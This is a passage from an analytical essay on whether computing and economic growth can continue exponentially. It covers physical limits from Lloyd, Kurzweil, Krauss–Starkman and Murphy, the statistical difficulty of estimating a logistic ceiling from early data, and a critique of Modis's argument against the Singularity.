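|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10^40 | 83 | 83 | 111 | 166 |
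| 1 kg, cold (Kurzweil) | 10^42 | 90 | 90 | 120 | 179 |
| 1 kg, hot (Kurzweil) | 10^50 | 116 | 116 | 155 | 233 |
| Solar system (Kurzweil) | 10^70 | 183 | 183 | 244 | 365 |
| Universe (Kurzweil) | 10^90 | 249 | 249 | 332 | 498 |

The waiting times differ far less than the ceilings because, under steady growth, each doubling takes the same time. The universe has 10^50 times the capacity of a kilogram of ordinary matter, but growth takes only three times as long to reach that ceiling. The starting point matters little for the same reason. Beginning with ten million H100s instead of one would take 23 doublings off every row.

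The doubling time has a much larger effect, since halving it halves the wait whatever the ceiling. Small changes in the doubling time also compound. With 116 doublings to go and a constant doubling time of two years, the wait is about 230 years. If the first doubling takes two years and each one after it takes 1% longer than the one before, the wait rises to more than 430 years. If each takes 1% less time, the wait falls to about 140 years.

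Steady growth would therefore reach even ceilings this high fairly soon. Lloyd made the same calculation in 2000, when computers were about forty orders of magnitude below his limit. He wrote that Moore's law would close the gap in only 250 years, though he thought it highly unlikely that growth would continue that long. The table also fits Kurzweil's expectation that limits will become an issue within a couple of centuries, even though his ceiling is immensely high.

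On these figures, much of the growth still lies ahead. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, counts about fifty years of Moore's law as 33 doublings, or roughly a ten-billion-fold gain. Another 116 doublings would be about three and a half times that many.

If growth follows a logistic curve, the formula gives the date of the inflection point. Most of the slowdown still comes late, because growth stays above nine-tenths of its original rate until a little over three doubling times before that point. With a two-year doubling time, that is about the last six of the 230 years before the inflection point.

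The bottom row of the table has a further problem, because nobody can collect matter from the rest of the universe fast enough. A civilisation expanding at the speed of light in all directions gains access to a volume that grows with the cube of time. In the thousand years its frontier takes to move from 1,000 to 2,000 light years away, that volume increases eightfold, while computing that doubled every two years would double 500 times. Exponential growth must therefore end once the civilisation has used the matter close to it. The 10^20 other stars raise the final total but can't postpone that date by much.

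### Limits for the universe, the Earth and the economy

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman of Case Western Reserve University looked for a limit that no civilisation could escape by spreading out. They started from the observation that the universe's expansion is accelerating. If the acceleration continues steadily, galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, recede so fast that signals from them can never reach us. Only a finite amount of matter lies within the horizon.

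In one hypothetical scenario, a civilisation sends out self-replicating machines that spread at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Machines that travel more than half the distance to the horizon can't send anything back, so only an eighth of the volume is usable. The expansion of space also weakens the returning radiation, on average to an eighth of its energy. The civilisation therefore collects about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, a sixty-fourth of the energy within the horizon.

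The horizon also gives off faint radiation at about 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero. A computer can't stay colder than this without spending energy on cooling, so Krauss and Starkman use this temperature as T in kT ln 2, the minimum energy per bit. Dividing the total energy by the energy per bit gives at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the entire future. They conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation.

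They don't explain how they convert bits to years, but starting from a single bit, it takes 399 doublings to reach 1.35 × 10^120, or almost exactly 600 years at eighteen months each. A civilisation that already processed 10^30 bits a year would have only about 300 doublings left, or 450 years. The end would also be abrupt, because each doubling uses as much as all the earlier ones together. The civilisation would have to process half of its total bits in the last eighteen months. Long before then, the speed of light would have kept it from growing at this rate, since collecting the energy takes billions of years. The 600-year figure is a very generous upper limit on how long Moore's law can last, rather than an estimate of when it will end.

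Energy use on Earth has a much lower ceiling but grows much more slowly. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, extends the world's present use of 18 terawatts (trillion watts) at 2.3% a year. He chose this rate because it is close to the historical one and conveniently gives a factor of ten per century. In just over 400 years, energy use would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In 1,300 years it would exceed the Sun's entire output, and 1,100 years later that of all the stars in the Milky Way. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so growth would have stopped long before it reached that last limit.

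Heat would limit energy use on Earth even if nuclear fusion supplied the energy. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. Murphy calculates the temperature at which the Earth would radiate as much energy as it received from the Sun and human activity together. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

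His earlier version on the blog Do the Math, which starts from 12 terawatts, shows how little time a higher ceiling adds. Covering all the land on Earth with 20% efficient solar panels would supply enough energy for 275 years of growth. Perfectly efficient panels would add 70 years, and covering the oceans as well would add another 55. Collecting the sunlight Earth now reflects would add 16 years.

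Murphy thinks energy growth will probably stop within decades, as population growth slows and fossil fuels run down, so he doesn't offer his calculation as a prediction. It is useful because it depends on so few assumptions about technology. It assumes that people stay on Earth, but moving into space would only extend the limit from 400 years to 1,300.

The heat limit also applies to computers. If all the computers on Earth gave off 1% as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, that heat alone would warm the surface by more than half a degree. At room temperature and Landauer's minimum energy per bit, those computers could erase about 4 × 10^35 bits a second, less than a millionth of what Kurzweil expects from a one-kilogram computer that runs cold. Whether computing on Earth could ever approach his figures therefore depends almost entirely on reversible computers, which nobody yet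 knows how to build at a useful scale.

Physical limits on economic growth are harder to estimate, because growth is measured in money. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate one in the essay *This Can't Go On* (2021). If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10^70 times as large as it is today. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky thinks this implausible and concludes that the growth people now regard as normal can only be a brief phase. Eight thousand years is short compared with the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed.

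His calculation assumes that value can't increase without limit while the number of atoms stays fixed. People can trade art, advice or software without using much more material, so the economy might keep growing after its physical inputs have stopped growing. Murphy argues against this. Suppose physical goods make up half of the economy when their supply stops growing. If the whole economy still grows tenfold per century, their share falls to 5% after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred. Food and energy would become almost free relative to incomes. But everyone needs them and their supply is fixed, so Murphy thinks their price would rise until they took up a stable share of spending, and growth would end.

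A shrinking share of the economy is less absurd than Murphy suggests. Farming once took up most human work and now makes up about 1% of the American economy, yet nobody has bought all the food and used it to extort everyone else. But farm output grew enormously as its share fell, whereas Murphy assumes a fixed supply. His argument gives a good reason to doubt that an economy can grow forever on constant resources, but it doesn't establish how large the economy could become first.

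Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees in a comment on Felten's post at Princeton CITP that even today's growth can't continue indefinitely. But he writes that the important question is whether there is still room for growth to rise to 10% or 100% a year before the limits take hold. He thinks most people would count a large enough rise as a singularity. Growing by Karnofsky's multiple of 3 × 10^70 would take 8,200 years at 2% a year, about 1,700 years at 10%, and only 234 years at 100%. A brief economic explosion is therefore compatible with every limit described here.

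### From a physical limit to a forecast

Kurzweil writes that because each bit needs so little matter and energy, "we can confidently predict the continuation" of the trends in information technology for at least a century. This does not follow, because some other limit may stop growth far below the physical one.

Growth can stop far below the physical ceiling, as it did with aircraft speed. The speed of light is more than a million times the cruising speed of an airliner, so in 1960 that speed could have doubled another twenty times before reaching the physical limit, but airliners have hardly become faster since.

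Kurzweil's remarks on energy have a similar gap. In the chapter Alan reprints, Kurzweil expects the world to need 30 terawatts in 2030 and says solar power could supply it all from 0.03% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But solar panels still provide only a small part of the world's energy, because people have to manufacture them, connect them to a grid and store the electricity for the night. Power supply, money and chip production could likewise limit the growth of AI in the near future.

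Some technologies are already close to their physical limits. Electric motors are 80–90% efficient, as Murphy notes, so no future motor can do much more with the same electricity. Pumps, hydroelectric plants and power lines are in a similar position. Lighting is a good comparison with computing because it also passed through a series of paradigms, from candles and gas lamps to incandescent bulbs, fluorescent tubes and LEDs, each giving more light for the same energy. The best LEDs are now only a factor of three below the theoretical maximum for white light, which leaves less than two doublings, although a chart of the whole series once looked like a trend that could continue indefinitely. Long-distance communication sped up most in the nineteenth century, when the telegraph replaced messengers on horseback. Signals now travel at or near the speed of light, so no invention can repeat that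 gain.

Critics of explosive growth use such cases to argue that the economy depends on many technologies at once. If computers improve a millionfold but motors, pumps and mines do not, the parts that can't improve will hold back everything that needs them, including the manufacture of computers. This is a reasonable argument about the speed of overall growth, but the examples are too selective to show that technology in general is near its limits. When it is 10°C colder outdoors than in, an ideal heat pump would deliver about thirty units of heat for each unit of electricity, and real ones deliver about four. A typical field turns about 0.1% of the sunlight it receives into food, and about 1% of the energy used for crushing rock goes into breaking it. Computing has far more room to improve than lighting, even on the cautious estimate for conventional chips.

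A lack of demand could also end growth early. Modis predicts that computing power will fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of the 10^50 operations per second that Kurzweil treats as its ultimate level, mostly because nobody will want more. He compares this to how drivers no longer ask for faster cars and nobody wants a thinner pocket calculator, which would have surprised the first users of either.

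This limit may be binding, and physicists' calculations can't rule it out. But the comparison with calculators is weak. A calculator that is too thin is awkward to hold, and a faster car is of little use on a road with a speed limit, whereas more computing power has so far kept opening up uses that were impractical before. Modis wrote in 2012, just as researchers were beginning to train large neural networks on graphics processors. The companies that followed them now want as many chips as they can get. That demand may not last, since it depends on whether more computing keeps producing results that people will pay for. Even so, Modis gives no calculation to support the number 25, and the two comparisons would fit a shortfall of 5 or 45 orders of magnitude equally well.

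### How much change fits under a lower ceiling

A Singularitarian can grant nearly all of this and reply that even a ceiling far below the physical one leaves room for enormous change. Modis's ceiling, twenty-five orders of magnitude below 10^50, is 10^25 operations per second. Kurzweil's comparison between his cold computer and all living brains implies about 10^26 calculations per second for humanity, or roughly 10^16 per person, so Modis's ceiling would equal about a billion human brains. Modis doesn't say whether it applies to one machine or to all of them together, but if one company could own a machine that powerful, most people would call the result a transformation. A cluster of 100,000 H100s already performs about 10^20 operations per second, and Modis's limit is about 100,000 times higher.

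Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several orders of magnitude, but the reply can hold despite a large error. If the actual limit for a one-kilogram computer were twenty orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's cold ceiling, the machine would still perform 10^22 operations per second, a million times his estimate for one brain. If that brain estimate were also a thousand times too low, the machine would still match a thousand brains.

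The human brain is strong evidence that the physical ceiling on intelligence is no lower than human ability. It weighs less than 1.5 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts and consists of ordinary matter. There is also no reason to think it is the best arrangement of matter for thinking. It has to fit through a birth canal and live on food, and its nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second at most. Machines don't have to share those constraints, and signals in a computer can travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

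The reply is convincing about the height of the ceiling, but it no longer supports the claim that growth will last very long. Getting from an H100 to 10^22 operations per second takes about 23 doublings, which would take 31 years at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every sixteen months. Under that ceiling, Kurzweil could be right about the transformation, and the speed of a single machine could still stop growing around the middle of the century.

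The reply also assumes that people will be able to afford machines this powerful and that more computing will keep producing more intelligence. Landauer's and Lloyd's limits are not evidence for either assumption.

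## Can a ceiling be estimated before growth slows?

The laws of physics allow a very high ceiling on computing, but some other limit may stop growth first. One way to estimate that limit is to fit an S-curve to the growth so far and read off the level where the curve flattens. Forecasters have done this with populations, epidemics and sales of new products. Their curves often match the past closely, but the forecasts tend to be poor unless the data already extend past the inflection point.

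Two logistic curves start at 1 and at first double every year. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 1,000,000.

| Years elapsed | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 7.94 | 8.00 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 3% |
| 7 | 114 | 128 | 11% |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 51% |
| 15 | 970 | 31,728 | 97% |

Few measurements of a technology are accurate to within 3%, so after five years ordinary error would hide the difference between 31 and 32, even though one curve's ceiling is a thousand times as high as the other's. After ten years the curves are easy to tell apart, but by then the lower one has reached its inflection point.

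In practice the task is harder than telling 31 from 32, because the analyst has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. An exponential with a doubling time of one year and three days stays within 1% of the lower curve at every annual reading up to year five. The analyst can therefore explain slightly low figures by slightly slower growth, without a ceiling.

### What early data can measure

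Sandberg and colleagues point out that early data show the growth rate but hardly anything about the damping term, and both the ceiling and the inflection point depend on that term.

The algebra is short for the logistic curve. If t0 is the date of the inflection point, the curve is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Long before t0 the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is approximately

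y ≈ (L e^(−k·t0)) × e^(kt)

The growth rate k sets the slope on a logarithmic chart, where anyone can measure it. But the ceiling L and the inflection point t0 appear only together, inside the first bracket. If the ceiling is twice as high and the inflection point comes one doubling time later, the bracket keeps the same value and the early curve doesn't change. A ceiling a thousand times higher, with the inflection point ten doubling times later, fits just as well.

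Sandberg and colleagues plot the fitting error for many combinations of L and t0 as more data arrive. At first a vast range of combinations fits equally well. Later the good fits form a long trench, and a single best fit stands out only once the data cover enough of the curve.

Statisticians measure such differences with Fisher information, which depends on how much a small change in a parameter would shift each data point, compared with the noise in the data. Once a logistic curve has doubled a few times, a 1% change in the growth rate shifts y by about kt(1 − y/L) per cent, while a 1% change in the ceiling shifts it by about y/L per cent. On the curve with a ceiling of 1,000, the two shifts at year five are 3.4% and 0.03%, so the growth rate has more than a hundred times as much effect as the ceiling. At year fifteen they are 0.3% and 0.97%. Sandberg and colleagues cite a study by Daly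 and others that found the same reversal in a sigmoid growth model, where early data were sensitive to k and largely insensitive to L, and data after the inflection point were the opposite.

The sensitivities also limit how precise an estimate can be. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) explains the Cramér–Rao inequality, which says that the variance of an unbiased estimate can't be smaller than the inverse of the Fisher information. If each reading has a 5% error and the growth rate and starting level are already known exactly, estimating the ceiling of 1,000 to within about 10% takes about 280 readings at year five. At year four it takes about four times as many, because the level is only half as high. If the growth rate and starting level also have to be estimated from the same data, with equal numbers of readings at the start and after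 each of the five years, the total rises to about 12,000. It rises this much because small changes in those two parameters can reproduce most of the effect of a change in the ceiling.

Sharp and colleagues found that, in simulated population data, readings from the early and middle stages of growth gave an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling. The ceiling was still identifiable, meaning that the data could in principle determine it.

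Karami, Smirnova and colleagues distinguish two senses of the word in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026). A parameter is structurally identifiable if ideal, noise-free data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the data people really have are good enough. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable, since three exact readings fix the whole curve. If the readings are equally spaced and u1, u2 and u3 are their reciprocals (1/y), the ceiling follows from

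1/L = (u1·u3 − u2²) / (u1 + u3 − 2·u2)

The lower curve in the table is at 7.9444, 15.7635 and 31.0378 after three, four and five years, and from these values the formula gives the correct ceiling of 1,000. If the last reading is 1% too low, the formula gives 437. If it is 1% too high, the result is negative, so no logistic curve with a ceiling passes through the three points.

### When perfect data are not enough

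So far the analyst has at least known that the curve is logistic. The logistic damping term, 1 − y/L, falls in a straight line from the start, and real processes need not behave like that. Sandberg and colleagues therefore write the growth equation more generally as

y' = k·H(y)·y

where H is a damping function that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. One of their examples is

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

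The function takes the smaller of the two values. Below half the ceiling it is always 1, so growth is exactly exponential. Above half the ceiling it falls steadily and reaches 0 at L. Because L has no effect on the curve below L/2, it can't be estimated from measurements there, even infinitely many without noise. A quantity that follows this function and is now at 32 might have a ceiling of 65 or of 10^30.

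Few real processes have such a sharp corner, and Sandberg and colleagues offer it only as a crude approximation. But some limits have little effect until growth is close to them. An industry that uses 1% of a region's electricity can double its consumption without much trouble, but it cannot do so once it uses 60%. Its earlier growth would give hardly any sign of that limit.

Even data that reach the inflection point don't determine the ceiling if the form of the damping is unknown. Sandberg and colleagues draw four curves that are identical up to an inflection point at a level of 0.5, after which H falls at a different rate on each. The slopes they give imply ceilings of 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. The familiar rule that the ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point holds only if the second half of the curve mirrors the first.

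Their simulated epidemic shows how a difference of this kind could arise. Sandberg and colleagues divide a population into group A, with 10% of the people, and group B, with the other 90%. They then compare two cases:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Immune in group A | 30% | 10% |
| Immune in group B | 80% | 0% |
| Incubation period in group A | 1 day | 1 day |
| Incubation period in group B | 1 day | 10 days |

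Only 25% of the whole population can catch the disease in the first case, compared with 99% in the second. Yet the two curves of total cases are indistinguishable for about 18 days, because the slow incubation in group B hides how many of its members are vulnerable. A forecaster who saw only those 18 days should have made the same forecast in both cases. Sales of a new product can raise the same problem. The first buyers are usually enthusiasts, and if they behave differently from everyone else, a forecaster can't learn from their purchases how many other people will eventually buy.

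An analyst can always get a number for the ceiling by assuming a logistic curve, but Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* proves that noise-free data would determine the final size of an epidemic under a generalised logistic equation, but the proof takes the equation as given, and the certainty comes from that assumption. The data are little help in choosing an equation. In 1998 the forecasting researchers Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known growth processes and found that how well a model fitted the data was an inadequate guide to which process had produced them. Many elaborate forecasting methods have the same problem because they include a sigmoid fit.

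Steady growth does rule out some S-curves. On a Gompertz curve, a common alternative to the logistic, the growth rate falls by the same amount with every doubling. At 1% of the ceiling, one more doubling lowers the growth rate by about 15%, so the line on a logarithmic chart bends long before the inflection point. Ten doublings at a constant rate are therefore good evidence against a Gompertz curve with a ceiling nearby, but they are no evidence against a logistic curve with a ceiling ten thousand times the present level, or against a process that will stop abruptly just above the present level.

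### Tests on simulated growth

Simulations let a researcher check estimates against a ceiling chosen in advance. Sandberg and colleagues used a logistic curve with a growth rate (k) of 1, a ceiling (L) of 1 and its inflection point at time 0. They took five readings, at times −5 to −1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They started with a range of possible values for each parameter, used the readings to update the probability of each value, and repeated the procedure 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known.

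They conclude that knowing more about the process improves the estimate. That is very plausible, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. They assumed that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, and the true value was 1, the middle of that range, so a program that ignored the data would have returned exactly the right answer. Without noise, the first three readings would have been 0.007, 0.018 and 0.047, all smaller than the noise, so the data can't have contributed much. The estimates also varied more from run to run when the growth rate was known, with a standard deviation of 0.19, against 0.14 when it was unknown.

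A similar test had a very different result. In December 2025 the mathematician John D. Cook wrote *Trying to fit a logistic curve* after seeing someone extrapolate from the left tail of one. He used the same curve and amount of noise, but took 16 readings at random times and used a standard program to find the best fit. He planned to repeat the fit a thousand times for each range of dates and report how much the estimated ceiling varied.

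| Dates of the readings | Level reached, as share of the ceiling | Estimated ceiling (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 to −2 | 12% | program found no best fit |
| −5 to 0 | 50% | program found no best fit |
| −5 to 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| −5 to 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

The first two fits still failed with more readings from the same dates. Cook doesn't report how often the program failed, and another program might have returned some number. But his second set of readings was larger than that of Sandberg and colleagues and ran closer to the inflection point, and it still produced no estimate, while their estimates were close to the true ceiling. The main difference is that they had excluded ceilings above 2 in advance, whereas his program allowed any ceiling. Most of the apparent accuracy of their estimates therefore came from the range they assumed.

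One of Cook's readers tried 10,000 readings between −5 and −2, using a method that always returns a range of plausible values. The range for the growth rate narrowed to 0.91–1.01, close to the true value of 1. The ceiling and the date of the inflection point remained poorly determined, because a change in one could still compensate for a change in the other.

The difficulty is sometimes overstated. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, sought a co-writer for it in *Maths writer cowritter needed*. He wrote there that his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute considered it well known that nobody can distinguish an exponential from a logistic curve until well after the turning point, though he couldn't find the result in the statistics literature. His own calculation in *Estimating logistic curves* is less pessimistic. He imagines an analyst who gives equal odds to the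 true logistic curve and to an exponential chosen to resemble it, then works out the smallest number of readings that could bring the expected probability of the exponential below one in sixteen.

| Data run up to this share of the ceiling | Readings needed, noise 0.5% of the ceiling | Readings needed, noise 5% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 6 | 69 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 38 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 14 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 6 |
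| 3/4 | 1 | 5 |

These numbers are minimums, because Armstrong's analyst knows both curves exactly and takes every reading where they differ most, and because some other exponential might be harder to rule out. Even so, a few accurate readings can be enough to detect a logistic slowdown at a quarter of the ceiling, well before the inflection point. Detecting a slowdown is easier than estimating the ceiling, and both are hopeless when the ceiling is thousands of times higher than the current level.

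Karami and colleagues have made the most thorough test. They simulated epidemics with a generalised logistic curve that levels off at 20,000 cases, generating 500 noisy data sets for each setting, and fitted the same kind of curve to the first 20 days, the first 30 and so on. The estimated growth rate became precise before new cases peaked, at the inflection point of the total. The 95% interval for the final size generally spanned a factor of ten or more unless the data ran to the peak or beyond. In the noisier simulations, the interval sometimes widened as growth began to slow, then narrowed sharply once the data included the decline in new cases.

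All these tests made forecasting easier, because the researchers fitted the same kind of curve that had produced the data. A narrow interval may also miss the true value. Across all the models that Karami and colleagues tested, 104 combinations of parameter and setting ended with narrow intervals. In 27 of them, the intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

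### Why fitted curves tend to flatten too soon

Sandberg and colleagues find that, before growth slows, the estimated inflection point tends to lie close to the present and the estimated ceiling tends to be about twice the current level. On a logistic curve these are the same error, since the inflection point comes at half the ceiling. An analyst could average many fits to get a fair estimate if the errors were equally likely in both directions, but averaging doesn't remove this bias.

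The bias appears in a simulated epidemic when a logistic curve is refitted as cases accumulate. The estimated inflection point moves forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrives, around day 20. A forecaster using this method would have predicted an imminent slowdown on almost every day of the growth phase, much as some oil analysts repeatedly predicted that world production was about to peak.

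Sandberg and colleagues suggest that twice the current level is in a sense a reasonable guess, because the current level is the only indication of scale in the data. Estimates may also be low because errors in one direction are more likely to produce a ceiling. In the three-reading example above, a reading 1% too low gave a ceiling of 437, while one 1% too high gave none. If analysts discard the fits that fail, the remaining ceilings will be too low on average.

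Another reason to distrust a fit that puts the inflection point at the present is that a randomly chosen moment is unlikely to fall near the middle of a logistic curve. The curve takes only a little over three doubling times to rise from a quarter of its ceiling to three-quarters, and it spends far longer near the bottom or the top.

Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. They also mention Modis's suggestion to make several fits with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling. But the estimate isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound, because, as they say, that depends on the form of the damping. If a process grows exponentially until it reaches nine-tenths of its ceiling, an estimate of twice the current level could be much too high.

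### Checking the growth rate directly

An analyst can look for damping without fitting a whole curve. Dividing the logistic equation by y gives

y'/y = k(1 − y/L)

The left side is the percentage growth rate. Plotted against the level y, it is a straight line that falls from k to zero at the ceiling. The growth rate is therefore 1% below its original value when y is at 1% of the ceiling, and 10% below it when y is at 10%. The table gives the figures for a quantity that originally doubled every 12 months.

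| Share of the ceiling reached | Fall in growth rate | Doubling time at the current rate | Years until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.0 months | 10.0 |
| 1% | 1% | 12.1 months | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 12.6 months | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 13.3 months | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 16 months | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 24 months | 0 |

This check uses the part of the data that contains information about the ceiling, but small errors can make it unreliable. If each annual reading has an error of 5%, a growth rate calculated from two successive readings is uncertain by about 10%, so the slowdown would be hard to see until about three years before the inflection point. Measuring growth over five years reduces the uncertainty to about 2%, but it mixes recent growth with growth from when the level was about thirty times lower.

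An analyst who finds no slowdown can still estimate a minimum for the ceiling. If the curve is logistic and the growth rate is definitely within 5% of its original value, the current level must be below 5% of the ceiling, so the ceiling is at least twenty times the current level. It could also be 10^20 times the current level, because the growth rate would be almost the same in both cases.

Browning and Simpson found this one-sided result in 2023 in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*. They simulated the growth of tumour spheroids, small balls of cancer cells grown in the laboratory, and fitted a logistic model to the radius. Data from 21 days gave a good estimate of the final size. They then used only the first five days but made the measurements ten times as accurate. They could still estimate the growth rate about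 as precisely as before, but they could establish only that the final size was larger than any size observed so far, with no upper limit.

Growth can also slow for reasons unrelated to a ceiling. Spending on a technology might drop for two years and then recover, or one paradigm might level off shortly before the next begins. Conversely, rapidly rising spending can hide that each improvement is getting harder to achieve. The check detects a slowdown, but people need to know its cause before they can say whether growth will keep slowing.

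### When an estimate can work

Estimates are much more reliable when the ceiling is known from something other than the growth data. A product can't have more than 100% of its market, and an LED can't exceed the theoretical maximum efficiency for white light. In such cases, an analyst can directly measure how much of the ceiling has been reached. For epidemics, the population is an upper limit, and a simple model gives a closer estimate. If each infected person initially infects R0 others, the outbreak reaches herd immunity once a share 1 − 1/R0 of the population has caught the disease. This share is one-third for an R0 of 1.5 and two-thirds for 3. But R0 is very uncertain early in a new epidemic, when people most need the estimate.

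Some forecasters use the rule that predictions become reliable once growth has reached a third of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that several ceiling estimates in the paper proposing this rule were much too low. A forecaster also has to know roughly where the ceiling is before applying the rule.

The curve is also symmetrical, so once growth has passed the inflection point, the ceiling can be estimated as about twice the level at that point.

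Data from real epidemics confirm how much the inflection point matters. For the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size stabilized once the data ran slightly past the inflection point. Knowing how the disease spreads could make them stabilize sooner. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers in the area drop every year from May, so the inflection point probably had to come before then. Fixing its date made the estimates converge faster, but they were close to the true final size only if the chosen date was close to the true date.

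*Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* examines the second phase of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto. New infections in that phase began to fall on 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the estimated total was 223 cases, with an interval of 200 to 247. Two weeks later, the estimate had risen to 249, just above that interval. The method could not identify the 24 May turning point until 31 May, a week later.

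Some uncertainty remains even after the peak. In *Predictability* (2020), Castro and colleagues fitted a model to the first wave of Covid-19 in Spain. With data from before the peak, the model gave only a 26% probability that there would be a peak at all. The peak came around 18 April, possibly because the government had tightened restrictions on 30 March, which a curve fitted to earlier cases could not have accounted for. Even with data up to 9 May, the date when active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

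Sometimes the final total is known only after growth has ended. When Karami and colleagues applied their method to the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco, they restricted the final size to between 28,310 and 30,000 cases, based on the record of the completed epidemic. This was reasonable because they were studying the other parameters, but a forecaster in the middle of the epidemic would not have known that range.

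### High and low ceilings fit the same data

None of these aids is available for computing power or machine intelligence as a whole. Nobody knows the total in advance, there is no reason to expect the curve to be symmetrical, and the growth data don't show which limit growth will hit first.

Kurzweil's long straight lines on logarithmic charts therefore can't support his claim that the ceiling is immensely high. His limit for a cold one-kilogram computer is 10^27 times the speed of an H100. If growth followed a logistic curve towards that limit, the growth rate would so far have fallen by one part in 10^27. With a ceiling only a thousand times above today's level, it would have fallen by 0.1%. Nobody could detect either reduction in real data, so the charts fit both ceilings equally well.

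The same result counts against a critic who argues that this exponential is about to flatten because every exponential becomes an S-curve. The premise is true, but it doesn't establish when growth will slow. If the critic estimates the date by fitting a logistic curve to data that haven't slowed, the fit is biased towards a nearby ceiling and would probably have shown one ten years earlier too. To make a good case, the critic needs either a measured slowdown with a cause that is likely to persist or an independent argument about what will run out.

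Continued growth gradually rules out low ceilings. If a logistic process doubles ten more times and its growth rate still shows no measurable fall, the lowest ceiling that fits the data rises about a thousandfold. But the data still set no upper limit on the ceiling, and a process with abrupt damping could stop growing at the next doubling.

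## Does Modis show that the ceiling is near?

The fullest published case for a near ceiling is Modis's 2012 chapter, "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". He argues that any trend that already looks explosive has little growth left, that several trends in Kurzweil's 2005 book are already slowing, and that society restrains runaway trends before they get far. The first argument is the most ambitious because it would establish a ceiling for any exponential trend, even when nobody knows what limits that trend.

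### From the "knee" to a factor of seven

Kurzweil had written that technology was reaching the knee of the curve. Modis takes "knee" to mean the time when a process that still looks exponential begins to have a very serious impact on society. He then works out how far below the ceiling the process must be at that time.

An S-curve departs visibly from its exponential, by 15%, at about 13% of its ceiling. A trend that still looks exponential must therefore be below 13%, so its ceiling is at least seven times its present level. Modis draws the upper bound from biology. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, a short version of the argument, he writes that a process that has covered less than 10% of its growth can't have a very serious impact on society. He compares it to a tree seedling, which animals can eat or trample until it reaches about a tenth of its final height. A trend at its knee has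 therefore covered at least 10% of its growth, and its ceiling is at most ten times its present level.

The 13% rule gives only a minimum for the ceiling, as growth data usually do. The claim that the ceiling is near rests entirely on the 10% rule, which assumes that large effects begin at a tenth of the ceiling. Kurzweil thinks computing already has large effects at a tiny fraction of its ceiling, so Modis can't refute him with a rule that assumes otherwise.

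The seedling example doesn't support the rule either. A rabbit can eat a seedling because the seedling is small compared with the rabbit, whatever height its species reaches. A redwood that will grow to 100 metres is out of a rabbit's reach at two metres, or 2% of its final height, while a dwarf Arctic willow never is. Social impact also depends on absolute size. Covid-19 overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy in March 2020, but most Italians caught it later. A survey that summer found antibodies in only about 7.5% of people in Lombardy, the worst-hit region, and 2.5% of all Italians.

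Modis's rule fails for computing, even on his own terms. He counts the transistor and the internet among the great milestones of history, so computing must have had a serious impact by 1995. Intel's Pentium Pro, released that year, had 5.5 million transistors. Even if the knee can come as low as 7% of the ceiling, the lowest share in his examples, the rule implies that no processor should ever have more than about 80 million transistors, a number Intel passed in 2002.

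Culpepper (2015), in *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, objects that Modis doesn't adequately explain what constraint sets his ceiling. The objection is fair, because the grass that limits rabbits in a fenced field can be measured, while the ceiling in the knee argument moves whenever people change their minds about when a technology became important.

### The three examples

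Modis supports the rule with three trends:

| Trend | When he puts the knee | Share of the fitted ceiling | Growth left from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total US oil produced since 1859 | early 1930s | 7% | 14 times |
| Transistors per Intel processor | about 2012 | 11–12.5% | 8–9 times |
| World population | about 1850 | 8% | 12–13 times |

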